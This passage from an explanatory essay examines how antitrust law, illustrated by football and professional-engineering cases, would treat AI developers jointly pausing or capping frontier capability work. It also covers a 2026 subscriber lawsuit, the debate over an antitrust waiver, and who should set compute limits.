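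In its Super League judgment of December 2023, the court held that the first defence isn't available for a rule whose object is to restrict competition. It also criticised the way FIFA and UEFA decided whether to allow rival competitions. Both sell their own competitions, so they had an interest in refusing. Such a body can still require rivals to get its approval, but it needs clear, non-discriminatory criteria set in advance, proportionate penalties, and a fair procedure.

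The midfielder Lassana Diarra won a similar case in October 2024. His contract with Lokomotiv Moscow had ended in a dispute ten years earlier, and he owed the club €10.5 million. Under FIFA's rules, any club that signed him might have had to pay part of it, so a move to the Belgian club Charleroi fell through. The court agreed that football has a legitimate interest in stable teams, but held that the rules went further than necessary and resembled an agreement among clubs not to hire each other's players. The rules relied on much the same idea as the Rozelle Rule, which had lost in *Mackey* nearly fifty years earlier. FIFA issued interim replacement rules in December 2024.

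Some spending caps could still be legal under these rulings, but the rulings suggest that a limit needs a stated purpose, evidence that a milder rule wouldn't work, and a procedure that gives competitors a fair hearing. If AI developers set up a joint body to approve each other's training runs, it would have UEFA's conflict of interest, probably in a worse form, because its members would also decide whether a newcomer could compete with them.

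### Why AI developers lack these defences

If AI developers agreed to cap their capability research, they would restrict two markets. They would buy less compute, which would hurt chip makers and cloud companies much as a salary cap hurts players. They would also improve their models more slowly, which would hurt customers.

AI developers have no players' union whose consent could protect the deal from antitrust law. Even if all their engineers unionized and voted for a ceiling, the ceiling would probably fail the conditions in *Mackey*, because it would mainly affect customers and suppliers outside the bargaining and would concern chips instead of wages or working conditions. Developers also can't easily claim the leeway that leagues get for rules their product depends on, because Anthropic can sell its models without agreeing on anything with OpenAI.

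AI developers could argue that a slowdown protects the public, but American courts have been unsympathetic to that kind of defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers might have stronger evidence of danger, such as a model that had failed a specific test, but a court would still have to decide whether antitrust law allows it to consider that danger.

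Felstead uses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how much depends on the form of the agreement. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work, and everyone resumes after meeting certain safety thresholds. The scheme could take four forms.

| Form | What developers do | Antitrust risk in the US |
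|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract with each other | Considerable, and a court might condemn it per se |
| Shared auditor | Each signs with the same auditor and promises to pause if it reports that a rival's model has failed | Still real, but with a better case for the rule of reason |
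| Legal requirement | They obey a law or regulation | None for obeying it |

The third form poses a legal risk for Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators. Evaluators who check each company's own promises create no agreement between rivals. But if each company promised the same evaluators that it would slow down whenever they confirmed that the others had slowed, a court could treat the separate promises as a single agreement.

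Compute disclosures carry a smaller risk. Rivals that exchange plans can coordinate without signing anything, and Felstead lists projected release dates and product strategies among the information that could cause legal problems. Publishing how a developer used its compute last month should be much safer than privately exchanging next year's budgets.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Subscribers soon tested the boundary between a shared opinion and an agreement. On 18 September 2026, six days after the chief executives endorsed Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies agreed to progress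 more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs also cite the employees' letter of July 2026, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They complain that rivals took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

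There was still no reported ruling in early December. The plaintiffs must first show that an agreement existed. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed more than similar behavior by rivals and a bare assertion that they conspired. Musk endorsed an opinion when he wrote that Amodei was right, but he promised nothing. Altman promised to admit evaluators but did not promise to slow down. Anthropic's later delay of its next model also looks unilateral, since no rival had to match it.

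A public statement can still cause legal trouble. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a public call with analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. The FTC treated the invitation itself as unfair competition. Amodei's essay differs in important ways, because it concerned safety and openly asked for the government's help. A company comes closer to making such an invitation when it says it will slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same, and a Lawfare article quotes a leading developer saying almost exactly that.

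The plaintiffs' account of the harm is more convincing than their evidence of a deal. Zhang and colleagues found that AI gets cheaper mostly because better models come out, so a real slowdown would cost customers something. Suppose it made a $20-a-month subscription worth 5 per cent less. Each subscriber would lose $12 a year, and 50 million subscribers would lose $600 million. Courts triple damages in antitrust cases, so the companies would owe $1.8 billion, more than the largest fine Anthropic could face under Europe's AI Act.

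### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei had anticipated this problem. In the September essay, he suggested that the government could help companies hold these discussions without itself taking part, but said the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

Both could be right, because they were talking about different things. Felstead thinks most joint safety work, such as sharing incident reports and testing each other's models, would probably survive a legal challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic did such testing on their public models in 2025. A shared limit on the speed of progress is much riskier, and a waiver that covered only conversations might not protect a limit agreed on during them.

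The Trump administration reacted coldly. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, since the regulations could keep out new competitors while the exemption let the established ones cooperate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The administration has since described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article says the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

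Antitrust specialists are also wary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked its panel of experts how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One feared that a law written by Congress would soon be out of date, and another said that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and gave no count of the answers, so its report is more a set of opinions than a poll.

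### Four legal routes

A single company needs no permission to hold back. Anthropic could delay its model without consulting a lawyer about the Sherman Act, as long as it really decided alone. But its rivals can carry on, and in Gan's model, restraint by one developer does little to reduce the risk.

Guidance is the quickest way to make cooperation legally safer. The US Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. *The Prompt* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update. The old guidelines presumed that some research collaborations were lawful if at least three other independent efforts could compete with them. That presumption would do little for frontier developers, because a slowdown only works if nearly all of them join. Felstead would like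 new guidelines to include a safe harbour for joint safety research, or at least a commitment to judge it under the rule of reason.

Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say, and the last answer might leave a company worse off than not asking. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official says that enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, which sounds like an invitation to apply. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing routes leave more room for coordination than the debate over a waiver implies. However, none of this guidance binds private plaintiffs, who brought the September lawsuit.

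A statutory exemption could stop antitrust suits. Felstead's main proposal is to amend a 1984 law on joint research. The law already requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government avoid triple damages, which would cut the $1.8 billion in the example to $600 million. It doesn't cover agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead would add an exception for safety pauses. A pause would need a specific trigger and a time limit, and it would have to be open to outside review. Felstead also supports a separate exemption for sharing information about dangerous models, like the one Congress created for cyber threats in 2015.

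Such a law is possible. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Felstead also mentions a route that may need no new law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that carry them out get a defence against antitrust claims. The president seems unlikely to use this power, given that his officials talk of moat-digging.

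Baseball shows why an exemption should have an end date. The Supreme Court exempted the sport from antitrust law in 1922 and kept the exemption in 1972, despite calling it an anomaly. Congress didn't restore antitrust protection for major league players until 1998. An American exemption also wouldn't bind European authorities, and every frontier developer wants to sell in Europe.

A limit imposed by government would solve most of these problems, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with anyone. Developers may campaign for it together, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying, including lobbying for rules that hurt rivals. The limit would still have to survive legal challenges from companies that oppose it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic importance.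 A regulator that relied on a vague older law to cap compute would probably lose, much as the Spanish football authorities lost the Dani Olmo case because the wrong committee had refused to register him.

| Route | Protection from antitrust claims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral restraint | Strong, if the company really decides alone | Rivals carry on |
| Guidance or a review letter | Some reassurance about government lawsuits | Doesn't bind private plaintiffs or later officials |
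| Statutory exemption | As strong as Congress makes it, but only in the US | Could protect a cartel, and nobody has to join |
| Government limit | Strong for companies that comply | Needs clear legislation and will attract lawsuits |

An exemption only lets developers agree to a limit, and any of them could still refuse. If the limit has to bind every developer, legislation is the best route. Guidance is worth having in the meantime, because it could be ready much sooner and would help with joint testing and audits.

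### Who should write the limit

Many critics object less to a slowdown than to letting the industry design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. Karpf points out that supervisors sit inside banks only because governments require it. Evaluators a company lets in voluntarily might earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, and would soon apply for jobs there. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

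Karpf's suspicion could be right even if no one is lying. A percentage ceiling suits the developer with the most compute and an equal ceiling suits its rivals, so two developers could sincerely disagree about which is safer, each favouring the one that suits it. Premier League clubs faced a similar choice between anchoring and the 85 per cent rule.

The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a state board controlled by the people it regulates has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. The case involved a North Carolina board, made up mostly of practising dentists, that had tried to stop non-dentists from selling teeth whitening. If California set up a compute board and filled it with people from Anthropic and Google, that board would also lack immunity unless the state actively supervised it.

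Still, the companies know more than anyone else about how developers use their compute, and a regulator that ignored them would probably write definitions that were easy to evade. They should therefore have to supply the data and be free to criticise a draft in public. Officials with no stake in any of these companies should choose the ceiling, publish their reasons, and let smaller developers, chip suppliers and customers challenge it before it takes effect.
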